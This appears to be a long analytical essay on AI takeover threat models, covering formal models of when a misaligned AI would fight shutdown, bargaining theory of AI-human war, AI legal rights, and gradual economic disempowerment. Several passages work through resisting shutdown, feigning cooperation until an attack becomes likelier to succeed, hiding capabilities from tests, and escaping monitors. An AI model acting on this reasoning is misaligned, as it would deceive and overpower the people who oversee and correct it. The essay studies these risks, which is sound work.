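An AI's ambition depends on the world it could actually get. A person might like to rule a peaceful and prosperous kingdom, but not if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. Having to share the winnings also makes success less valuable. If an AI needed four equal partners to win and valued resources in proportion to their amount, success would be worth only 0.2 to it, on a scale where sole control is worth 1. It would then prefer a peace worth 0.6 even if victory were certain.

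Carlsmith argues that older arguments for AI risk, such as those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, depend heavily on the assumption that takeover will be very easy. In these arguments, the AI is almost sure to succeed and has many ways to take over, so few other factors matter. Even a slight preference for control is enough because there is hardly any risk of failure to weigh against it, and an AI that refuses to use one method can find another that it doesn't mind.

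One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made one. A takeover could raise its confidence to 100%, but if a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip, the AI should try only when its chance of success is above 99.9%.

Inhibitions also matter more when takeover is hard. If an AI could win only by deceiving people or breaking into data centers, training it to dislike those things might stop it, even if the training was imprecise. An AI with many ways to take power would be much harder to restrain this way.

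This does not make powerful AI safe, and Carlsmith agrees that the situation would be extremely frightening if AI systems could take over so easily. But weaker systems will probably come first, and their motives matter because people may be able to use those systems to make later ones safer. He also admits that his six-premise 2021 report paid too little attention to what an AI would gain and lose by seeking power.

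Readers of the essay disagreed about how good peace would look to a misaligned AI. One expected the AI to value peace at very close to zero, because it would share almost none of our values and would not believe promises to share the future with it. If peace were worth 0.02, the AI would need only a 2% chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile. The same reader expected an AI that saw peace as the better option to choose plans that looked harmless but gradually improved its chances of success.

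Another reader thought that violent takeover might not be worthwhile even if it were easy. Wars are wasteful, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its work and buy an enormous number of them. The reader pointed out that billions of people live together without fully sharing each other's values, and they rarely try to overpower one another.

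The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. Most people are about as strong as their neighbors, need one another's help and live under laws that punish violence. An AI much stronger than everyone else might not face these constraints. AIs also have no property rights today, so an AI could not legally sell its work and keep the money.

### A model of confrontation

Denis Saklakov's model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calculates when a misaligned AI would fight to avoid being shut down. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns one unit of reward for every step in which it keeps running. The model uses three quantities:

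- *γ* (gamma), the *discount factor*, is the value the AI puts on a reward one step from now, compared with the same reward today. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth half as much as one today.
- *p* is the chance that humans shut the AI down in any one step while it remains under their control.
- *C* is the one-time cost of fighting, measured in steps' worth of reward.

A peaceful AI receives its reward until somebody shuts it down:

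value of peace = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

If the AI fights, it gives up the current step's reward and pays the cost. From then on it is safe forever:

value of fighting = γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, peace is worth 50.25 units of reward to the AI, and fighting is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the fight. The AI should therefore fight if it would lose less than 48.75 units, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. The next table shows other cases.

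| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of peace | Value of fighting before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 100 | 99 | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The AI in the last row should never fight, even if fighting costs nothing and humans have a 50% chance of shutting it down at every step. It cares so little about future rewards that protecting them isn't worth losing one step's reward. An AI that faces only a 1% risk of shutdown per step and could fight at no cost should fight if its discount factor is above about 0.91.

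Saklakov also uses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, according to which avoiding shutdown is the best strategy for most goals in a wide class of situations. He concludes that misaligned AI will almost always want to fight eventually. But an AI that wants to avoid shutdown may still choose not to fight if it would lose too much by fighting, and his own figures include AI systems in that position.

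### When is conflict the only stable outcome?

Humans can also act first. In the second part of the model, they either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

Let Δ (delta) be the value of fighting minus the value of peace. If Δ is negative, peace can be an equilibrium, because an AI that humans trust would do worse by fighting, and humans would lose a useful AI by shutting it down. Saklakov argues that if Δ is zero or positive, conflict is the only stable outcome. Humans know that an AI they trusted might attack, so they try to shut it down, and the AI expects this and fights.

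This result needs extra assumptions. When Δ is exactly zero, the AI has no positive reason to attack, so peace is possible but fragile. When Δ is positive, conflict is an equilibrium only if an AI that humans are about to shut down does at least as well by fighting back as by giving in. If fighting back would harm it further, it might give in.

Even when Δ is negative, both sides may attack if each expects the other to. Peace would also require humans to know that the AI had nothing to gain by fighting, and Saklakov points out that checking this could take an impractical amount of computation. An AI with harmless goals could therefore end up in a conflict because people did not trust it.

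### What if the attempt can fail?

The assumption that every attempt succeeds removes the main reason most AI systems would have for not trying. Saklakov makes it for simplicity, and it can be relaxed. Suppose the AI wins with probability *q*, and a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. It should then fight if

q × γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C > 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

For a discount factor of 0.99, the AI needs at least the following chance of success.

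| Chance of shutdown per step | Fighting costs nothing | Fighting costs 10 | Fighting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% | 78% | 98% |
| 1% | 51% | 61% | 81% |
| 10% | 9% | 19% | 40% |

The AI that would always fight under the original assumption now needs a better than 50% chance of success if it faces a 1% risk of shutdown. If the risk is 10%, it should fight even with a 10% chance of success, provided the fight itself causes no losses. Threatening to shut down more AI systems could therefore provoke more attempts to take control, unless the same measures also made those attempts much less likely to succeed.

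If its chance of success is fixed, the AI also has no reason to wait. Suppose instead that the AI facing a 1% risk has a 60% chance of winning now but would have a 90% chance in 20 steps. If fighting itself loses the AI nothing, attacking now is worth about 59 units, never attacking about 50, and attacking after 20 steps about 76. The AI should cooperate for 20 steps and then fight, and people watching it cooperate might conclude that it preferred peace.

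The model understates the AI's incentive to fight in one respect, because winning brings the AI nothing except safety from shutdown. If controlling the world also doubled its reward per step, fighting would be worth 198 before costs. If fighting cost nothing and had more than a 51% chance of success, the AI would then have a reason to fight even if it believed a human promise never to shut it down.

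The model also does not allow for offers or promises. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) makes this objection to games in which each side moves only once and must attack or surrender. Such games leave out the possibility that humans could show over time that they are willing to cooperate.

### Why a deal should normally be better than war

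In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a theory that political scientists use to explain wars between countries. The theory starts from the fact that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys some of what the two sides are competing for.

If an AI and humanity were equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each would expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, like the two rival AIs in the earlier example. This is each side's *disagreement payoff*, what it gets if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than fighting.

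If the AI's chance of winning a war is *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the AI will accept any share above p(1 − d), and humans will accept any share above (1 − p)(1 − d). These two minimum shares add up to 1 − d, which leaves *d* for the sides to divide. As long as war destroys something and both sides know the odds, both will prefer some deal to war.

| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI would accept | Least humans would accept | Deals both prefer, as a share for the AI |
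|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 56% | 24% to 44% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 72% to 92% |

A stronger AI can demand a bigger share, but the range of possible deals is just as wide. The reader who thought violent takeover might not be worthwhile made a similar point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, saying that as takeover becomes easier, an AI can also get more by compromise, so it doesn't necessarily gain more by fighting.

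However, the AI's choice depends on the share of resources it has in peacetime. If it had only 5% and expected 40% from a war, it would prefer war until humans offered it much more. Such an offer might prevent a war but still leave humans with little say over their future.

The model also becomes less useful when one side is vastly stronger. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of the resources, it would demand at least 98.9% of them. Goldstein therefore limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power and compares more extreme cases to people stepping on anthills.

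### What can prevent a deal

Deals can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources, the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and humans think they have a 60% chance. The AI then demands at least 56% of the resources and humans demand at least 48%. These add up to more than 100%, so no deal satisfies both. In general, with this level of destruction, a deal is possible only if the chances that the sides give themselves add up to no more than 125%.

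Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind to be common between humans and AI. The two sides have no earlier war to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in new situations, and may interpret the same evidence differently from people. Some people may be so used to thinking of AI as a tool that they feel certain of victory. They would then insist on at least 80% of the resources, and an AI that gave itself more than a 25% chance of winning would rather fight.

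Either side could try to correct such mistakes by revealing its strength, but both have reasons to bluff. A misaligned AI also has a reason to stay quiet, because bargaining with its developer would reveal that it had different goals, and the developer might retrain it instead of negotiating. The AI might therefore be unable to safely propose a deal, even one that both sides would prefer to war.

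Even when the sides agree about the odds, they may not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a war today but will have a 90% chance next year. The resources are worth 100 units in each year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of them in both years, and the winner would get the rest.

- If humans fight now, they expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 units over the two years.
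- If they wait, they get at most 100 units this year. Next year the AI will demand at least 72 units, what it would then expect from a war, so humans will get at most 28. Their total is at most 128.

Humans therefore do better by attacking now. Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave humans 80 units each year. Humans would get 160 in total, and the AI would get 40 instead of the 16 it could expect from a war now. But in the second year the AI could get more than its 20 units by fighting, and humans have no way to make it keep the agreement.

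Political scientists call this a problem of *shifting power*. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. He expects AI to cause larger and faster shifts, since new models can gain abilities suddenly and AI systems may help build more powerful ones. An AI that expects humans to attack before it grows stronger also has a reason to attack first.

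Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who agreed to let the AI improve itself. Neither side can easily make even a small concession on such questions without making the other's next demand harder to resist.

Two sides at war may still want to limit it. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Countries can get this confidence from shared customs, such as sparing civilians or staying behind a border. An AI may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and its computers may be in the middle of human cities.

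To address these problems, he suggests better tests of AI capabilities, which would help the sides agree about the odds, and slower growth in those capabilities, which would make promises easier to believe. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict would have a recognizable border. Better tests would be useful whether or not war was likely. A separate territory seems much riskier, because it could also give misaligned AI systems a secure place to build their strength.

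### Would legal rights make peace more attractive?

At present, companies own their AI systems and may delete them whenever they like. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this legal arrangement encourages conflict. They illustrate the argument with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides have the same payoffs.

| One side's choice | The other side leaves it alone | The other side attacks |
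|---|---|---|
| Leave the other side alone | 3,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with legal punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work almost entirely for them but could not destroy it. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, so the right might seem to solve the problem.

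This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack brought humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of it to stop it from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have to trust humans not to repeal the law later, when doing so might benefit them.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because there might be nobody left to enforce it after the war. But courts could enforce billions of smaller contracts. For instance, an AI might supply a cure for a disease in return for computing power that it could use for its own goals. Each exchange would leave both sides better off and give them more to lose from a war.

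If trade raises each side's payoff from lasting peace from 3,000 to 6,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, a side does best by not attacking when it is more than 50% sure that the other side won't attack. If peace is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so trade makes peace easier but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would also help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

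The proposal would give AI systems the lawful route to wealth that the reader of Carlsmith's essay had in mind, but they could use that wealth to buy more computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI should lose its rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous, and they argue that granting rights would still reduce the overall risk. That conclusion depends on how well people could monitor what AI systems buy, and on whether the starting point is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible.

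### What if the AI needs nothing from humans?

Trade can be worthwhile even for an AI that is better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of its research is worth $1,000, and it could repair a server in one hour while a person would need ten. If the AI pays the person $200 for the repair, it can spend that hour on research and come out $800 ahead. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Salib and Goldstein expect it to keep people useful to AI systems for longer than many others think.

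But here the AI's only alternative to hiring the person is doing the work itself. If a robot could do the repair for $50, the AI would gain $950 and have no reason to hire the person. It might also want the energy and land that people need to live. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain by trading, but not why the stronger one should keep the weaker one around if something cheaper can replace it.

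Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for an AI that needs no human help and could win a war with almost no losses or risk. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because even a slightly risky war could lead to large losses, and people facing defeat might destroy the resources it wanted. That is a good reason to expect many capable AI systems to prefer trade. But if those systems keep improving, their gains from trade may shrink while their chance of winning rises, which makes the argument less reassuring.

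This brings back the problem of shifting power. An AI that will need people for only ten years has a reason to trade peacefully for those ten years and then attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that their proposal avoids this problem because trade benefits both sides, but that works only while both sides expect the benefits to last. People who foresaw the end of those benefits might refuse to grant the rights, and an AI that foresaw their refusal would face the original dilemma again.

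## Could humans lose control without a fight?

An AI that prefers trade to war could still end up with most of the world's resources. If AI systems can hold wealth, and their wealth grows faster than everyone else's, their share of the total rises every year without any attack.

Suppose AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold the other 99%. If AI-held resources grow 10 percentage points a year faster, with continuous compounding, the two sides become equal after

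ln(99 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.10 = 4.6 ÷ 0.10 = 46 years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the gap in growth is 50 points, they become equal after about 9 years. The next table gives the time for other starting shares.

| Share that AI systems hold at the start | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 461 years | 92 years | 18 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 46 years | 9 years |
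| 10% | 110 years | 22 years | 4 years |

Cutting the AI systems' starting share from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the time they need, so the starting share matters much less than the growth gap.

AI systems' wealth could grow faster than people's even if both earned the same return, because people have to spend some of their return on living. People can match an AI's return by buying shares in the same fast-growing companies. But if both sides earn 12% a year, and people spend 10 percentage points of that while AI systems reinvest everything, the AI systems' wealth grows by 12% a year and people's by only 2%.

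### Who keeps the earnings?

The calculation assumes that AI systems keep what they earn, but at present their owners keep it. Suppose AI-held resources earn 15% a year and everyone else's grow by 5%. If owners or tax collectors take half of the AI systems' earnings, the gap in growth rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.5, and AI systems take 184 years instead of 46 to hold half of all resources. If they take two thirds, AI-held resources also grow by only 5%, so the AI share does not rise.

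The law could change this. Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), joins Salib and Goldstein in proposing that AI agents should be able to own property and make contracts. AI systems might also get resources that nobody meant to give them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds such a leak to a standard equation for the growth of capital, meaning things like machines and buildings:

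growth of capital = output − human consumption − resources that unverified AI agents extract − wear and tear

If an economy produces 100 units of output, people consume 70 and 20 replace worn-out capital, 10 are left to add to the capital stock. If agents extract 4 units, the stock grows more slowly, and if they extract 15, it shrinks. The paper predicts that this will end more often in a sudden breakdown, when many connected agents fail together, than in a slow decline. But the agents may waste what they take, so the extraction can make people poorer without giving any AI control of the future.

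*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a world in which AI does accumulate wealth of its own. As long as the AI respects human property, it and people both build up physical capital. Growth accelerates, but the AI gets all of the extra growth and a rising share of the economy. The paper also predicts that physical capital, such as computers and robots, will limit growth once AI can do all the thinking, so a gap of 50 points might be hard to sustain for nine years.

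People could become much richer in such a world. If their resources grow by 3% a year and AI-held resources by 13%, people will be four times as rich as they were at the start by the time AI systems hold half of all resources. Ninety-two years from the start, people will be 16 times as rich but hold only 1% of all resources. Whether they could keep that 1% depends on what the AI systems would gain by taking it and what would stop them.

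### What a bargain guarantees

Goldstein argues that a deal is usually better than war. Mohseni finds that humans may prefer a peaceful deal to no deal and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

An invented example without AI shows how this can happen. A farmer earns $50,000 a year until a factory opens upstream. The factory's owner wants to build a road across the farm and offers terms that would leave the farmer $30,000 a year. Without a deal, the factory will use most of the river's water, and the farmer will earn only $20,000. The farmer should accept, but will still earn $20,000 a year less than before the factory opened. Bargaining guarantees the farmer only the disagreement payoff, meaning what the farmer would earn without a deal. The factory's arrival lowered that payoff from $50,000 to $20,000.

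In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI side is the whole population of AI systems, which mostly acts as a single party. The result depends on the following quantities:

- The AI's *independence* is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help.
- The *cost of disagreement* is what each side loses if bargaining fails. For humans it is a fraction of what they had before AI, and for the AI it is a fraction of its potential output.
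- *Bargaining power* covers other advantages, such as patience and speed.
- *Care* is the weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal, from 0% to 100%.

If humans get a share *x* of the resources, their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where *s* is how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, *s* is 1 and humans have all the resources, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI technology makes resources five times as productive, *s* is 5, and humans need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

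### When trade stops protecting people

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all and would lose nothing if bargaining failed. It will then pay humans only for what they add to its output. An AI that is 70% independent can produce 70 units alone or 100 with human help. If it gives humans a fifth of the resources, it still produces 80, so both sides gain. An AI that is 90% independent can produce 90 alone, and giving humans a fifth would leave it with only 80. The condition for a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is therefore

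independence < 1 − share humans need = 1 − 0.20 = 80%

provided that it takes no more than a fifth of the resources to keep people working. The next table shows the most that an uncaring AI would give.

| AI's independence | Largest share it would leave humans | Human welfare with that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 145% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |
| 95% | 5% | 35% |
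| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. Making the AI ten times as productive multiplies its output by ten both with and without human help, so human help still accounts for the same fraction of its output.

Below 80% independence, a good deal is possible, but humans may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives humans only enough to keep them working and make them prefer the deal to no deal. For example, if humans would lose half their welfare without a deal, even an AI that depends on them completely could give them just 7.6% of the resources, leaving them half as well off as before AI. In Mohseni's main illustration, humans need a third of the resources, so a good deal is possible until the AI is 67% independent. But the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and trade alone stops protecting humans when the AI is only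 about 34% independent.

When AI systems compete for human help, humans get more in return, but never more than that help is worth. Competition between humans reduces what they get, and if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would get without a deal. Humans have real leverage only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computer chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite with such control stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. The rest of the population becomes worse off at 50%, though mainly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose.

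Humans also have leverage if they can harm the AI when bargaining fails. If humans need a fifth of the resources and the AI is fully independent, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. Suppose they could destroy 30 of a potential 100 units. If the AI's capability then grows tenfold and their ability to do damage stays the same, they could destroy only 3% of its potential output, and the threat would no longer protect them.

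People could halt AI development before reaching that point, if they knew when they were getting close. Mohseni shows that they may not be able to learn this from capability tests. An AI that expects people to halt it for being too capable has a reason to hide what it can do, whether or not it cares about people. If the AI values continuing at 10 and tests catch 30% of concealment, hiding is worthwhile whenever its downsides total less than 7. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labor, chips and power. This seems a good idea, partly because a factory's need for workers is harder to fake than a test score.

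### How much would the AI have to care?

Once the AI is fully independent, and humans have no way to hurt it, only its care for them can keep them as well off as before. Write κ (kappa) for capability, the amount of the AI's own goal that it can achieve with each unit of resources. Whatever the bargaining rules, its care must be at least

κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

where *x* is the share humans need. To give humans that share, the AI sacrifices κx of its own goal in return for 0.63 of human welfare. With *x* equal to a fifth and a capability of 10, it gives up 2, so its care must be at least 2 ÷ 2.63, or 76%.

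| AI's capability | Least care under any bargain | Care needed if AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 35% |
| 10 | 76% | 84% |
| 100 | 97% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The percentages depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal and human welfare, so nobody could test a real AI and find that its care was 84%. But in any fixed units, the required care approaches 100% if the AI's goal is *insatiable*. A goal is insatiable if, as the AI gets more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is insatiable because better technology turns each ton of metal into more paperclips, but wanting a million paperclips isn't, because the AI has no use for more metal after the millionth.

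Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's quantities, once with an insatiable goal and once with a goal whose value did not grow with capability. Trade alone was enough in 37% of cases with either goal. Humans needed an AI with at least 90% care in 42% of cases with the insatiable goal, but in none with the other goal. These percentages depend on the ranges of values tested and are not probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimistic result comes from assuming an insatiable goal.

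The caring AI systems must also keep their resources, so one generous AI is not enough if less caring ones can outgrow it. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth and each earns 20% a year. One gives half its earnings to humans and the other gives nothing. At first humans receive a quarter of all AI earnings. But the generous AI's wealth grows by 10% a year and the selfish one's by 20%, so humans receive less than a fifth after five years and only about 7% after 20. Mohseni proves a more general result of this kind, which resembles the tipping point among AI variants.

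### Are humans cheap to keep?

Barnett is more optimistic about AI systems that don't share our values. He thinks conflict is usually wasteful, and that satisfying people would take only a small share of a much richer economy's resources. An AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them, because they would no longer be in its way. Similarly, few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, though it would be easy.

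Barnett distinguishes relative from absolute wealth. He compares the arrival of AI agents to immigration, which reduces existing citizens' share of political and economic influence but can make everyone richer through trade. He would not call this harmful in the way a military invasion is.

Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI can get what it wants without affecting anything humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI can harm them without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The economics writer Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs, but he makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to divert the energy that people need to live.

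The disagreement is partly about whether an AI would lose more by dispossessing humans or by supporting them. Suppose a fully independent AI could take everything humans own by giving up 1% of its potential output. If humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before AI, the AI gains far more than it loses by taking those resources. But if better technology means humans need only half a percent, the AI does better to leave them alone. Barnett's conclusion follows if the resources needed to support humans shrink faster than the output lost in dispossessing them. Mohseni doubts this, since technology can reduce people's need for food, land and energy only up to a point. Neither of them has data on how these amounts will change.

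Growth also helps if the AI cares about people somewhat. If humans' use of resources becomes more productive as fast as the AI's capability grows, and the two start at the same level, the required care stays at 73% even when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. This is much lower than 99.8%, but an AI that didn't care at all would still have no reason to give humans anything.

People may also want more than comfort. One reader of Barnett's post thought that we might end up in an artificial paradise that we could never leave. In an extension of the model, humans value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI, as well as consumption. Suppose control makes up 30% of what they value, the AI has achieved 80% of its goal, and humans with full control would have a 50% chance of making it change course. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will then accept human control only if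 its care is at least

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3) = 57%

If the chance of correction were 10%, it would need only 21%. The better human oversight works, the more an AI has to care about people to tolerate it. This result is a stronger answer to Barnett than the warning about capability because it doesn't depend on insatiable goals, whereas someone who wanted only a comfortable retirement could reasonably ignore that warning.

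### Will people always have something to sell?

Mohseni accepts that, because of comparative advantage, human work could always add something to AI output, but points out that people will keep their standard of living only if their work adds more than they need. If they add 3% to the AI's output but need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before, trade will continue on terms that leave them much poorer.

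Wages would probably fall toward the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If computing power can do an hour of accounting for $2, nobody has to pay a human accountant much more than that. People might keep a larger role if new tasks for them kept appearing, as they have after earlier automation. In that case the AI might never become fully independent, and Mohseni's condition could hold indefinitely.

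Some unequal partnerships have ended badly for the partner that was no longer needed. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria for energy, but one single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do one of their essential jobs. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people have property and political rights, so the comparison applies to them only if those rights stop protecting them.

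### Can ownership and law do the job?

The economist Robin Hanson expects that people could live on income from their property, as retired people do, even if their work were no longer useful, provided that humans and AI systems obey the same law. Barnett adds that a legal system can punish AI agents that steal, which gives agents of limited capability a reason to trade instead.

In Mohseni's model, the law protects people by penalizing those who take their property. If the AI is 95% independent and humans need a fifth of the resources, the law must be able to deprive it of more than 15% of its potential output. A court could do that if police can enter the buildings that house the AI's computers. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law against a much more capable AI. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. If AI remains a tool, they depend on the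 people who control it.

AI systems might enforce the law for their own sake. An AI with property has reason to worry when another AI takes property from somebody weaker, because it may be next. But AI systems could protect one another's property and make an exception for humans. A reader of Barnett's post argued that all the AI systems would gain by agreeing to this and dividing humans' property among themselves. People have often made such exceptions, with laws that protected settlers' land but not the land of the people who already lived there.

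Another reader expected AI agents with rights to multiply quickly, gain political influence and perhaps abolish the legal protections of a shrinking human minority. Barnett replied that population limits could prevent overcrowding, and that scarcity would make creating new agents less profitable. This reply addresses the worry about resources better than the worry about politics, because an AI majority with the power to change laws could also change the population limits.

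Ownership and law seem likely to work well while AI systems still need people or can be deterred by punishment. Hanson and Barnett give less reason to expect them to last once neither condition holds. Mohseni doesn't prove that they can't last, because growing AI independence and declining human leverage are assumptions of the model. Laws that people write while they still have leverage might also shape the goals and habits of later AI systems, and a model with fixed goals leaves out this effect.

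### Losing control by handing it over

Humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human work and thinking. As AI replaces both, that dependence disappears, and people lose a source of influence they never had to fight for.

In one version, called *relative disempowerment*, people keep a good deal of wealth, through investments or government payments, while the share of income that goes to human labor falls toward zero. In an invented example, people receive and spend all 100 units of an economy's income today. Later the economy produces 1,000 units, and people receive 210, nearly all from investments and government payments. They are about twice as rich, but someone or something else now decides how to spend the other 79%, and businesses will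 mostly serve that demand. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into building computers for calculations that mean nothing to people.

Similarly, governments might lose their incentive to help people if most tax revenue came from AI. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI output, compares this future with *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or other natural resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Such governments have less need of their citizens' support. The paper proposes putting new taxes in place before other governments lose the incentive to help people.

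The paper lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most citizens of such states are very poor, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little say in government, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. Institutions may survive such wealth if they were there before it, though Norway still needs its people's work and taxes.

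*The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a formal model of one part of this process, in which people lose skills by relying on AI. *H* is human skill, *K* is AI skill and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, all between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small term that lets people with no skill start learning, and assuming that everyone delegates equally, the model is

dH/dt = a × H(1 − H)(1 − D) − b × H × D

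dD/dt = D(1 − D) × (g(K − H) + w × D)

People learn from the tasks they still do at rate *a* and forget the skills they don't use at rate *b*. They delegate more when AI is better than they are (with strength *g*) and when other people delegate (with strength *w*).

Suppose all four constants are 1, human skill is 0.8 and AI skill is 0.7. If people start by delegating 5% of tasks, their skill rises and delegation falls. If they start at 20%, their skill falls and delegation rises, even though they are better than the AI at first, because social pressure outweighs the difference in quality. As their skill drops, the AI becomes the better choice and delegation rises faster.

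The model shows how people could become dependent on AI through choices that each look harmless. But I chose the constants for illustration, and real ones could give a different result. The model also leaves out owners, governments and the AIs' goals. People who can't do a job themselves may still decide what they want from it, as airline passengers do when they choose their destination.

Another weakness of gradual accounts, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption, although wars, shortages or political opposition could stop it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the process as inevitable, but some interruptions would only delay it. If a disaster destroyed half of all AI-held resources, a growth gap of 10 points would make up the loss in about seven years, and a gap of 50 points in less than a year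 and a half. To prevent the outcome, people would have to change the growth gap or who keeps the earnings.

To stay in control, humans would also need to be able to reverse a decision to hand control to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki count humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A city that lets an AI run its power grid has not lost control of the grid if its engineers could take over again next week. But if no such engineers remain, and switching off the AI would leave everyone without heat in winter, the city may still have the legal right to take back control but no realistic way to do so.

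## How well do the models' inputs rest on evidence?

Researchers can measure some of the models' inputs in today's AI systems, such as how often an agent gets a forbidden action past a monitor. Other inputs describe systems that don't exist yet, so modelers have to extend current trends. For a few, such as the share of future agents that will be misaligned, there is no trend to extend, so modelers have guessed.

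Two studies give the best picture of the measured inputs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) graded the experiments that people cite as signs that AI could escape human control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) combined 29 tests into one score and compared it with simulated misbehavior. The best source for one of the extrapolated inputs is AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, whose results appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

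| Input | Kind | Best evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents deceive people, cheat or resist shutdown | Measured | Some do in staged tests, which Uuk and colleagues consider weak evidence |
| How often misbehaving agents escape a monitor | Measured | In simulations by Huang and colleagues, one model misbehaved unnoticed in 32% of cases |
| How likely an agent is to succeed in adding copies | Partly measured | Two studies with opposite results, neither covering the whole process |
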